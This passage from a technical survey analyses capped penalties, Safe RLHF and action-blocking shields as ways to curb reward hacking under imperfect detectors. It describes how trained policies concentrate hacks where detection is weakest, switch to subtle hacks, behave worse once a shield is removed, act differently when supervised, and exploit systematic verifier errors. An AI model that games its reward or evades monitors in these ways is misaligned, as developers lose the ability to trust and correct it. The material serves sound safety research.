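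where γ is the discount rate for future costs and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of actions can change the expected cost from any one state. For long tasks this guarantee is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the allowance above d is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. Stooke and colleagues also point to an earlier comparison on the Safety Gym benchmark, in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as this algorithm or better.

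### An average cap is a quota

A cap on the average rate of flagged behavior still allows some misbehavior, and the policy maximizes its reward by using that allowance in the situations where misbehavior raises the task reward most.

Suppose that half of the problems are easy, with p = 0.6, and half are hard, with p = 0.1. The average is still 0.35, and a cap of 0.10 permits hacks in 6.7% of rollouts. But a hack adds 0.9 to the expected reward on a hard problem and only 0.4 on an easy one, so the best policy never hacks the easy problems and hacks 13.3% of its attempts at the hard ones. The penalty weight settles at 1.2, the break-even value for hard problems. If 5% of all problems were impossible to solve honestly, the policy could hack every attempt at them and stay under the cap.

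The cap also favors hacks that the detector often misses. If a second kind of hack is equally rewarding but flagged only 30% of the time, each one raises the expected number of flags by 0.25 instead of 0.75. The same cap then permits this hack in 20% of rollouts and allows a mean reward of 0.48, compared with 0.393 for the easily detected hack. A capped run can therefore shift from obvious to subtle hacks while its flagged rate stays at 0.10.

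Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained an agent to cross a grid with separate 1% limits on stepping in lava and on running its battery low. With their preferred method, the multipliers adjusted until both violation rates had risen towards the limits, so the policy was using up its allowance of violations.

A loose cap can have no lasting effect. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to decline harmful requests while capping the average probability of harmful help, as judged by a second model. With a cap of 0.20, the weight rose to 0.98, then returned to zero by step 53 of 80. The final model gave harmful help on 12.0% of held-out adversarial prompts, compared with 12.2% without a cap. Caps of 0.10 and 0.05 lowered the rate to 7.6% and 6.5%.

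Setting a separate cap, with its own weight, for each kind of problem or offense would stop the policy from concentrating its misbehavior in one kind. In the two-group example, a cap of 0.10 on each group would limit hacks on hard problems to 6.7%. However, each group would need enough rollouts for a usable estimate of its flagged rate.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

With an imperfect detector, the flagged rate includes false positives and leaves out missed hacks. If b is the true share of hacks, the flagged rate is t·b + f·(1 − b). Setting this equal to d and solving for b gives

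permitted share of hacks = (d − f) / (t − f)

| Cap d | Hacks permitted, t = 0.8 | Hacks permitted, t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | honest work breaks the cap | honest work breaks the cap |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0575 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 6.7% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 60% |

To permit a true rate b, a developer should set the cap at d = f + b·(t − f). For b = 1%, the cap is 0.0575, only 0.0075 above the false positive rate. With so small a margin, the developer has to measure the flagged rate precisely, and reducing its standard error to half the margin takes about 3,400 rollouts. The developer also needs an equally precise estimate of the false positive rate. If f is actually 0.03, a cap of 0.0575 permits 3.6% hacks, and if f is 0.06, even a policy that never hacks would exceed the cap on average.

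If the cap d is below f, the weight λ rises without limit as long as the policy keeps making ordinary honest attempts. At d = 0.03 and η = 1, an honest policy exceeds the cap by 0.02, so λ rises by 0.02 at every update. Once λ passes p/f = 7, an empty file earns more reward than an honest attempt, and the policy can meet the cap by giving up on 40% of its attempts. This failure is easy to overlook because the flagged rate falls.

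Many implementations set a maximum for the weight λ. Han shows that if the weight and policy settle, they settle in one of three states. In the first, the weight is between zero and its maximum, and the true rate equals the cap minus the detector's bias (its average score minus the true rate). In the example, the bias is 3.3 percentage points at a flagged rate of 10%, so the true rate is again 6.7%. The cap does not determine the outcome in the other two states, where the weight stays at its maximum because the measured rate never falls to the cap, or at zero because the measured rate is already below it.

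Han's main experiments capped both harmful help and refusals of benign requests at 0.10. The detector was a frozen 4-billion-parameter model whose answer probabilities served as scores. It ranked harmful responses well, but gave benign responses an average refusal score of 0.18, although the labeled rate was 0.02. The cap on refusals was therefore impossible to meet. The weight on that cap rose to between 1.5 and 3.0, which discouraged refusals that were already rare, and the cap on harm had little effect. Averaged over three runs, the rate of harmful help was 7.6%, compared with 8.9% without caps.

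Han then used about 200 labels per question to fit a correction that maps each score to the rate observed among labeled training responses. The correction reduced the bias to about 0.01, and harmful help fell to 4.8%. Removing the refusal cap or loosening it to 0.26 helped less than the correction.

Another test distorted a different detector's scores but kept their order. Raising each score to the power 0.3, which inflates it, raised both weights to their maximum of 10 in every run. Cubing the scores, which shrinks them, reduced the weights to zero, and harmful help returned to 12.2%. The AUC was the same in all cases, so a high AUC is no evidence that a cap will work.

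The correction has to match the responses that appear during training. The bias on harmful responses changed as the policy learned, so Han took the labeled responses from throughout an uncapped run. The same problem affects the other rules.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first large application to language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Annotators compared responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labeled each response as safe or unsafe. The reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons, while a separate cost model learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels to give harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

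Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit of zero on the cost of every response. They judged this too difficult to guarantee by reinforcement learning and capped the average cost instead. The cap was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. They updated the logarithm of the weight λ, which keeps λ positive, and estimated the cost from a moving average. They also divided the whole objective by 1 + λ, so increasing λ shifts the emphasis from helpfulness to safety without making the update larger.

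Human annotators judged that the starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, the rate was 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model also scored 364 Elo points higher than the starting model on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. (A 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four.) The cap does not account for all of these gains, because each round also used new preference data, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous model.

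A comparison of the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence about the cap itself. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but did worse than the adjustable weight in GPT-4's evaluations.

When a cap applies to average cost, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. For example, if half of the responses have a cost of −13 and half a cost of +7, the average is −3, so the policy meets a cap of 0 even though half of its responses are harmful. This can happen in practice. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model to an average cost of −0.58, just inside their limit of 0, but with a reported spread of 16.70. If the costs were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the responses would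 have costs above zero, and so be harmful. Capping the rate of yes-or-no flags prevents this offsetting, because no response can count as less than zero violations.

### Limits stricter than an average

A limit that applied to every output, rather than to the average, would allow no violations. But a language model normally gives some probability to any sequence of tokens, so training alone cannot reduce the probability of a violation to exactly zero. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also consider the per-output limit hard to solve with neural networks, and they limit the average instead. To enforce a limit on each output, a developer needs a component that checks outputs or actions before they take effect.

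A high-probability limit still applies to the average, but it requires strong evidence that the policy meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues describe one such method, HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee. In the simplest such test, a developer could measure the flagged rate on 1,000 new rollouts and accept the policy only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is below the cap. With a cap of d = 0.10, a measured rate of 8% would pass, but 9% would fail because the upper end is about 10.5%. This protects against accepting a policy through luck, but not against hacks that the detector misses. Chittepu and colleagues also mention RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, so very safe responses cannot simply cancel out very harmful ones.

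Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the cap but replace the moving multiplier with a fixed weight that applies only above the cap:

maximize mean(R) − λ·max(mean(flag) − d, 0)

For rewards between 0 and R_max, the best policy for this objective exceeds the cap by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε. In the running example, any λ above 0.87 keeps the policy within the cap, because the penalty for exceeding it is then larger than the extra reward. The bound would require a weight of 100 to keep the excess below 0.01. Mathematicians call a penalty exact when a finite weight enforces the limit completely.

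The exact penalty removes the slow build-up of λ but still allows flagged behavior up to the cap. At λ = 2, an ordinary penalty removes the incentive to hack at any flagged rate, while the exact penalty has no effect until the rate passes 0.10, and the best policy still hacks in 6.7% of rollouts. In training, the penalty switches fully on or off based on a noisy estimate of the flagged rate, so the rate may still fluctuate around the cap. Pandit and colleagues criticize Lagrangian guarantees for holding only on average over training, but their own limit applies to an average over responses.

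They also replaced the cost model. Five responses to one prompt produce ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can dominate training and push the less safe of two harmless answers into the unsafe range. In one example, Safe RLHF's cost model gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to advice to call a locksmith, while theirs, trained only on safety labels, gave it 0.05. In a capped run, such errors raise f and use up the allowance. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, but this figure reflects both the new cost model and the new penalty.

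Other successors mainly reduce the compute needed for training. Du and colleagues need two trained models, while Safe RLHF needs three. Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged. They find λ by a simple search on a small set of prompts, then generate several responses to each new prompt and return the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost.

### Making the weight work in GRPO

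Safe RLHF used an older training algorithm, PPO, which estimates advantages with a second trained model. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel an adjustable weight, just as it can cancel a fixed one. In Han's set-up, the task reward for a harmful prompt was 1 − s, where s is the detector's harm score. Adding a penalty with weight λ makes the total 1 − (1 + λ)·s, and the division cancels the factor 1 + λ. Raising the weight then doesn't change the update or lower the flagged rate, so the weight keeps climbing. In three runs it reached 3.2 to 4.7, while the rate of harmful help was 10.2%, no better than the 8.9% without a cap. Dropping the division lowered the rate to 6.1%. Normalizing reward and cost separately before applying the weight gave the 4.8% reported above, but with about twice the KL divergence from the starting model.

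A test-based reward doesn't depend on the detector's score, so the cancellation is usually only partial. Girgis and colleagues show that when reward and costs are combined before the division, the effective weight on each cost is λ times that cost's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Changing one weight therefore also changes the influence of the others. Girgis and colleagues also normalize each signal separately, and acknowledge that this no longer exactly optimizes the original Lagrangian.

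Both versions were tested on a driving benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter model. A collision or leaving the drivable area reduces the benchmark's score to zero. The table compares training directly on this score with capping the rate of each of three violations at 1%. The synthetic follow-up scenes test whether the model can recover from mistakes.

| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, follow-up scenes | Stayed in drivable area, real scenes |
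|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Benchmark score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
| Caps, combined before normalizing | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Caps, normalized separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |

Girgis and colleagues argue that the veto-like reward did poorly because it provided no learning signal. Even the best policy trained with a cap left the drivable area in 7.2% of the real scenes, compared with a target of 1%. The test scenes were deliberately difficult, and a cap applies only to the rollouts the policy produces in training.

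On grade-school mathematics, the same group rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint, reversing the usual roles. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly when they normalized the two signals separately, compared with 73.1% when they combined the signals before normalizing. A developer could likewise make a detector's score the constraint when it matters more than the task, but the policy would then gain no reward for exceeding the required pass rate.

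A weight taken from a capped run is not always as effective when it is kept fixed in later runs. Han tested this with the second detector. In the run with a cap of 0.10, the weight peaked at about 2 and ended at 1.42, and harmful help was 7.6%. A new run with the weight fixed at 2 gave 8.1%, but one fixed at 1.42 gave 12.0%, almost the same as with no cap. The higher weight earlier in the capped run had evidently accounted for much of the reduction in harmful help. The weight of 2 did not work as well for the first detector, where it left harmful help at 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for a corrected cap in the same set-up.

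## Blocking actions before they run

A cap on the average rate of violations still allows some violations. A shield can rule them out entirely, because it checks each action before it runs and blocks or replaces any that would break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing rules in running systems.

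The shield needs a safety specification and an abstraction. The specification defines which sequences of events must never happen. It is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing. The abstraction is a simplified model of the environment that can leave out rewards and probabilities but must include every way the real environment might respond to each action.

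An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome for the agent. It finds every state from which the agent can still avoid a violation, whatever happens. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in this set, so it blocks some actions long before any harm occurs. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-liter water tank that must not overflow. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for 3 seconds and can let in 2 liters per second, so the shield blocks opening it when the level is above 93 liters.

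A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

### A shield for a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent may edit the tests while debugging, but the original tests must be back in place when grading starts, which happens when the agent submits or runs out of turns. The agent can work on the solution, back up the tests, edit them, restore them from the backup, or submit. Backing up edited tests overwrites the backup of the originals.

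To build the shield, we work backward from the end:

1. With no turns left, edited tests break the rule.
2. With edited tests and no clean backup, the agent can never repair the tests, so a violation is certain however many turns remain.
3. With edited tests, a clean backup and one turn left, only restoring is safe. With more turns left, the agent may also work on the solution or edit the tests again, but it may not submit or overwrite the backup.
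4. With original tests and a clean backup, editing is safe if at least two turns remain, one to edit and one to restore.
5. With original tests and no backup, editing is never safe.

The table follows a post-posed shield through one rollout.

| Turns left | Tests | Clean backup | Agent proposes | Shield runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | original | no | edit tests | back up tests |
| 3 | original | yes | edit tests | edit tests |
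| 2 | edited | yes | work on solution | work on solution |
| 1 | edited | yes | submit | restore tests |
| 0 | original | yes | (grading starts) | |

The result depends on the abstraction. If the restore command sometimes fails once before it works, trying to restore the tests on the last turn could leave the edited versions in place. A correct abstraction would include this possibility, and the shield would then require a restore attempt with two turns left.

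### What an exact shield guarantees

If the abstraction covers everything the environment can do and the agent starts in a safe state, no rollout breaks the specification, even at the start of training when the policy is poor. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible: it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) extends the safety guarantee to agents that see only part of their environment. For rules about states to avoid, the guarantee holds even if the model includes transitions that never happen, as long as it omits none that do.

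Learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, because the shield and the environment together form a new environment. This result holds only if the agent observes the shield's state as well as its surroundings. In the example, the agent would need to know whether a clean backup exists.

The guarantee covers only what is in the specification. The shield above protects the test file, but it would allow a solution that exits before the tests have run, one of the hacks that Baker and colleagues found. Shell commands can also change a file in many ways, so recognizing an edit to the tests is itself a detection problem. Making the file read-only avoids this problem and acts as a very simple preemptive shield.

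### Which action gets the credit

When a shield replaces an action, the policy receives a reward for an action it did not choose. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four ways to handle this.

| Method | What the update uses | What the policy learns about the blocked proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposal | The proposal, with the reward that followed | It is as good as the substitute |
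| Credit and penalize the proposal | The proposal, with that reward minus a penalty | It is worse than the substitute |
| Credit the substitute | The substitute, with the reward that followed | Nothing directly |
| Use both | The substitute with its reward, and the proposal with the penalized reward | It is worse than the substitute, which the policy learns to imitate |

The comparison used a simulated drone that had to hold its position despite disturbances, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Penalizing the proposed action gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Crediting the substitute action reduced performance when the shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. The effect was clearest with PPO, which assumes that its training data come from the current policy. GRPO is a variant of PPO, so it likely has the same problem.

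Penalizing unsafe actions does not always help. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid without hitting walls or a moving opponent. Only the agent that submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the best path. Agents with penalties found worse paths. The drone results are stronger evidence because this experiment used only one small environment, but they also come from a simple control task.

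### How large the penalty must be

In the running example, suppose the shield uses the imperfect detector and the agent can still finish the task honestly after a hack is blocked. A policy that tries the hack first earns 1 if the detector misses it and 0.35 on average if the detector catches it, for an expected reward of 0.48. That is 0.13 more than the 0.35 expected from honest work alone. Under a veto, trying the hack earns 0.13 less than honest work.

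With a penalty μ for each block, honest work pays better when

μ > (1 − t)(1 − p) / (t − f)

This assumes that an honest attempt loses only the penalty when it is falsely blocked, and that the shield does not block the honest work that follows a caught hack. The minimum penalty is 0.17 at p = 0.35 and 0.27 at p = 0, compared with 0.87 and 1.33 without blocking. The penalty can be much smaller with a shield because blocking already removes most of the gain from cheating.

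The penalty has to apply to every block, not just once per rollout. If each new hack has an independent 20% chance of getting through, at least one of five attempts succeeds 67% of the time. If the penalty applied only once, an agent with unlimited turns could keep trying until a hack worked and earn 1 − 0.8μ on average, which would bring the break-even value back to 0.87.

Letting the agent try again after a block is still useful. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) tested a shield on trained language models in a file-system sandbox. With a 3-billion-parameter model, blocking unsafe calls and asking the model for another raised the success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. The model tended to change file permissions before getting the required confirmation. After a block it went back to get it, which it couldn't have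 done if the rollout had been stopped.

### Shields in language-model training

Recent shields for language-model agents mostly operate after training. *SiLR* (2026), which simulates the effect of each proposed tool call before allowing it, comes closer to a training method because its verifier can also supply step-by-step rewards during training. Blocking a language model's actions during reinforcement learning appears to be largely untested, so a developer has to work out how to assign credit when an action is blocked.

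For example, a GRPO group might contain two honest attempts that pass, four honest attempts that fail, and two attempts that begin with a blocked hack, one of which then passes honestly while the other fails. Without a penalty, the successful rollout with the blocked hack gets an advantage of +0.625. All its tokens share this advantage, so the update reinforces the proposal to cheat along with the honest solution. A penalty of 0.25 per block lowers the advantage only to about +0.44. The other blocked rollout gets −0.56, so the update discourages the hack on balance, but the successful rollout still reinforces it. A more precise penalty would give the tokens of the blocked proposal their own negative advantage and leave the rest of the rollout unpenalized.

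Training usually assigns no credit to the substitute action. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains tool-using agents with GRPO, excludes tool outputs from the update so that the policy learns only from text it wrote. If the training code treats a substitute action as tool output, it credits the action the policy proposed instead, with or without a penalty.

A preemptive shield changes which tokens the model can produce. *MENTOR* (2026) does this for trained agents by adjusting the probabilities of tool names and arguments. Suppose a policy assigns a 60% probability to editing the tests, 30% to working on the solution and 10% to submitting. If the shield forbids editing, the other two rise to 75% and 25%. Training on these adjusted probabilities has no direct effect on the preference for editing, which returns when the developer removes the shield. Training on the original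 probabilities avoids this, but the update treats an action sampled 75% of the time as if its probability had been 30%. This biases the update unless the training code corrects for the difference.

### Policies that depend on the shield

With a perfect shield and no penalty, proposing a hack and working honestly earn the same reward, so the policy has no reason to stop proposing hacks. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a post-posed shield must stay in place after training, whether or not blocked proposals incur a penalty.

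Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield that blocks unsafe actions, using agents that played a two-player version of Snake. In every case, agents performed better during training with the shield. But in most experiments, when the shield was removed after training, they behaved less safely than agents trained without one. This happened even when agents received a negative reward for each blocked action.

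*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an agent's response to blocking also depends on its learning algorithm. The agent in the paper chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, then either completed it or exploited a flaw in the reward. In simulation, the reward was 0 for completing the task and 1 for using the exploit. In reality, the rewards were 2 and 3. Before a real task, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy, and if the simulated agent used the exploit, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

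For each algorithm, all 100 runs produced the same policy. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as if nobody would modify later actions, chose the real task and tried to use the exploit, so the supervisor kept stopping it. A version of Sarsa that accounts for future interventions chose the simulation and used the exploit there. An evolutionary method, which selects policies by their total reward, avoided the exploit in simulation and used it in reality, earning the full reward of 3.

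GRPO is closer to the evolutionary method because it also reinforces whatever produces the most total reward, so it is likely to favor policies that get around a shield if training finds any. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning's policy in this case, despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Carr and colleagues propose removing the shield gradually, so that the agent learns to imitate it. This is suitable when unsafe actions also earn low rewards. But if a hack earns the full task reward, removing the shield would teach the agent to hack, unless a veto or penalty replaced it.

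A developer can measure how much the policy depends on the shield by counting blocked proposals, or by evaluating the policy in an isolated sandbox with the shield off. A low number of executed violations is not evidence that the policy has learned to behave well.

### Probabilistic shields

An exact shield blocks any action with even a tiny chance of leading to an unavoidable violation, which may leave the agent with few options. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used risk estimates instead. In Könighofer and colleagues' version, the shield calculates each action's chance of leading to a violation within the next k steps and blocks actions that are too much riskier than the safest one available. At least one action always remains, but if k is small, the agent can still end up in a state where every action is dangerous.

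Such shields can work well in practice. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained with a probabilistic shield in small gridworlds slipped into lava only a few times. Agents without one earned a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

However, limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Three actions with a 10% risk each lead to a violation 27.1% of the time. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the acceptable risk is above zero, no shield can in general both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

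Their proof, adapted to coding agents, shows why. Suppose each rollout takes place in one of two repositories, chosen at random, and the policy may tamper in at most 50% of rollouts. A policy that tampers in only one of the repositories meets the limit, but one that tampers in both exceeds it. The shield sees only one repository in each rollout, so its decision can't depend on what the policy would do in the other. If it allows tampering in both repositories, a policy can exceed the limit, and if it blocks tampering in either, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

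Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield uses the worst case for anything it can't observe and always enforces the limit, but in their experiments it permitted only the same actions as an exact shield. Their optimistic shield uses the best case and blocks few actions, but the total risk can exceed the limit. A third design starts from the exact shield and adds permitted actions from past rollouts, one at a time, as long as the worst-case risk stays within the limit. It needs many rollouts to become permissive.

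### Learned shields

All these guarantees require a correct model of the environment, so they don't hold if a learned detector decides what to block. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), a shield learned during training reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behavior by about 77% in a car-racing task.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch an agent play Atari games for 4.5 hours and block "catastrophic" actions. They then trained a classifier to take over. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden behavior was simple, the agents committed no violations. In Road Runner, where the forbidden behavior was losing a life on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

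An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier had failed. The agent could collect more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, so this violation increased its reward, as a reward hack does. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, and the classifier did not recognize the situation. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the classifier, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

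In the same study, a penalty without blocking never reduced the violation rate to zero, even though the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in Pong or Road Runner. In Pong, the agent seemed to forget the penalty for entering the forbidden zone once it had stopped going there. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A shield prevents such lapses from causing violations only while it is active.

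Collecting enough labels can take a long time. For Pong, the classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophic actions. These occurred about once in 166 observations, so collecting them took about four hours. After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophic actions, they occurred once in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues estimate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

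### What false blocks cost

When a detector's false flag leads to a penalty, a good action becomes less attractive, but the agent can still try it and learn where it leads. Blocking the action prevents the agent from learning this. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that errors in a shield can remove the best safe actions.

Suppose a task requires the agent to update an outdated test, and the detector mistakes this for tampering 95% of the time. The shield then reduces the chance that an attempt solves the task honestly from 35% to 1.75%. A group of eight attempts would contain at least one success 97% of the time without the shield, but only 13% with it. With an additive penalty, all the successful attempts would remain in the data, and a flagged success would still earn more than a flagged failure.

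Penalties for false blocks also add up over a long rollout. If the detector wrongly blocks 5% of actions, an honest agent that takes 40 actions gets two false blocks on average. At μ = 0.17, the penalties total about 0.34, which nearly cancels the agent's expected reward of 0.35. The false positive rate per action therefore has to be far lower than the rate that would be acceptable for a whole rollout.

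Developers have moved the cut-off in opposite directions during training. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low cut-off, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the task. This prioritizes safety from the start. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) gradually lowered the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.125, using a shield based on a learned model of the environment. In one environment, training started with the shield off. Starting leniently makes sense when the detector is still unreliable and early violations do little harm, as in a sealed coding sandbox.

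A sandbox also lets the developer check for false blocks by running a sample of blocked actions in disposable copies of the environment to see whether they break the rule. The results can then serve as new training data for the detector.

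## How detector errors carry through each rule

In the examples so far, the detector catches 80% of hacks and flags 5% of honest attempts. Developers rarely know either rate exactly, and both can change during a run.

### How much error each rule tolerates

The table starts from t = 0.8 and f = 0.05 and changes one rate at a time. For the penalties and the veto, it gives the values at which hacking starts to earn more than honest work. A cap always allows some hacking, so its row instead gives the value of t below which a cap of d = 0.10 allows hacks in more than 10% of rollouts, and the value of f above which honest work alone exceeds the cap.

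| Rule | Lowest t, p = 0.35 | Highest f, p = 0.35 | Lowest t, p = 0.1 | Highest f, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, λ = 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.95 | none (hacking pays even at f = 0) |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 2 | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Veto | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.91 | none (hacking pays even at f = 0) |
| Cap, d = 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Under a fixed penalty, only the difference t − f matters, so a one-point rise in f does as much damage as a one-point fall in t. Under a veto, a false flag lowers the reward only if the attempt would otherwise have passed, so its effect is multiplied by p. At p = 0.1, f would have to rise by ten points to match the damage from a one-point fall in t. A cap is most sensitive to f because false flags use up the allowance directly.

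With a penalty of λ = 2, an empty file earns more than honest work once the false positive rate f exceeds p/λ. That limit is 0.175 at p = 0.35 and 0.05 at p = 0.1, and the example's false positive rate is already 0.05. This penalty looks the most tolerant of detector errors only if this failure, which occurs first, is ignored.

### Random errors

These limits assume random errors: every hack has the same chance of being missed, and every honest attempt has the same chance of a false flag. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied the broader problem of rewards that differ from the true ones, and found that standard methods do poorly even under strong simplifying assumptions. Recent work focuses on verifiers, the programs or models that decide whether an answer is correct. In that work, a "false positive" is a wrong answer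 that the verifier accepts, which corresponds to a missed hack, and a "false negative" is a correct answer that it rejects, which corresponds to a false flag.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how random errors affect GRPO. Let J be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If x is the policy's share of wrong answers, then

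rate of change of x = −η·(J/σ)·x²(1 − x)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors only slow the process. If J is zero, the policy drifts without learning. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors reproduced the change of direction at J = 0.

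For a detector, the matching quantity is t − f, which is 0.75 in the running example. But this doesn't guarantee that training moves away from hacking. Rad and colleagues give all wrong answers the same chance of a reward, whereas under a veto an honest failure never earns one and a hack earns one 20% of the time. The direction of training therefore depends on the sign of the honest attempt's expected reward minus the hack's. On the average problem (p = 0.35), this gap is +0.13, compared with 0.35 for a perfect detector, so the random errors slow learning. On the hard problem (p = 0.1), the gap is −0.105, so the same errors reverse it.

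Random errors can also lower the final result. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a KL penalty of fixed strength, training on noisy rewards settles at a lower accuracy than training on clean ones. In the running example, with β = 0.1 and p = 0.35, a veto with a perfect detector reduces the odds of hacking to 3% of the reference model's. A detector with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05 reduces them only to 27%, and further training doesn't help because the KL penalty already balances the weaker reward.

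In experiments on grade-school mathematics, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 74.3% accuracy when trained with a perfect verifier. Accuracy fell to 69.4% when the verifier accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones, and to 48.4% when these rates were 40% and 50%. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that sampling more rollouts per prompt did not close such gaps.

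It is less clear which error does more harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, notes that Rad's coding model scored 20.8 without errors. At the same J, it scored 16.0 when wrongly rejected answers dominated and 14.6 when wrongly accepted ones did. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs* instead found that wrongly rejected answers reduced accuracy faster. The models and tasks differ, so neither result settles the question for a detector. The relative harm there also depends on the combining rule, as the table shows.

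It also matters whether errors affect a whole group of rollouts together or each rollout separately. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and inverted test results with a probability of 10%. The final validation reward was 0.884 without errors, 0.883 with whole groups inverted together, and 0.863 with rollouts inverted separately, although they ran that last version only twice. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage but keeps its size, so with an error probability q the expected advantage is 1 − 2q times the correct one. Separate errors can create differences between rollouts that deserve the same reward, and dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies those differences. A detector that judges rollouts one at a time is likely to make separate errors, which are more harmful.

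### Errors tied to recognizable features

Most detectors make systematic errors that depend on something in the rollout, such as a file name, a coding style or a type of task, so average rates can be misleading. Suppose 90% of hacks redefine the test function and the detector catches 87% of them, while the other 10% write the expected answers into the program and it catches only 17% of those. The average detection rate is still 0.8. But under a veto, the second type of hack earns 0.83, compared with 0.33 for an honest attempt. A fixed penalty would need to exceed 5.4 to deter it, and at that level an honest attempt earns only 0.08. The limits in the table therefore apply to each recognizable type of hack separately.

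Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic errors on sums of decimal numbers, using a verifier whose errors they could choose. When the verifier also accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving early. The model mostly kept its correct reasoning and added the word at the start. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi. The model wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number.

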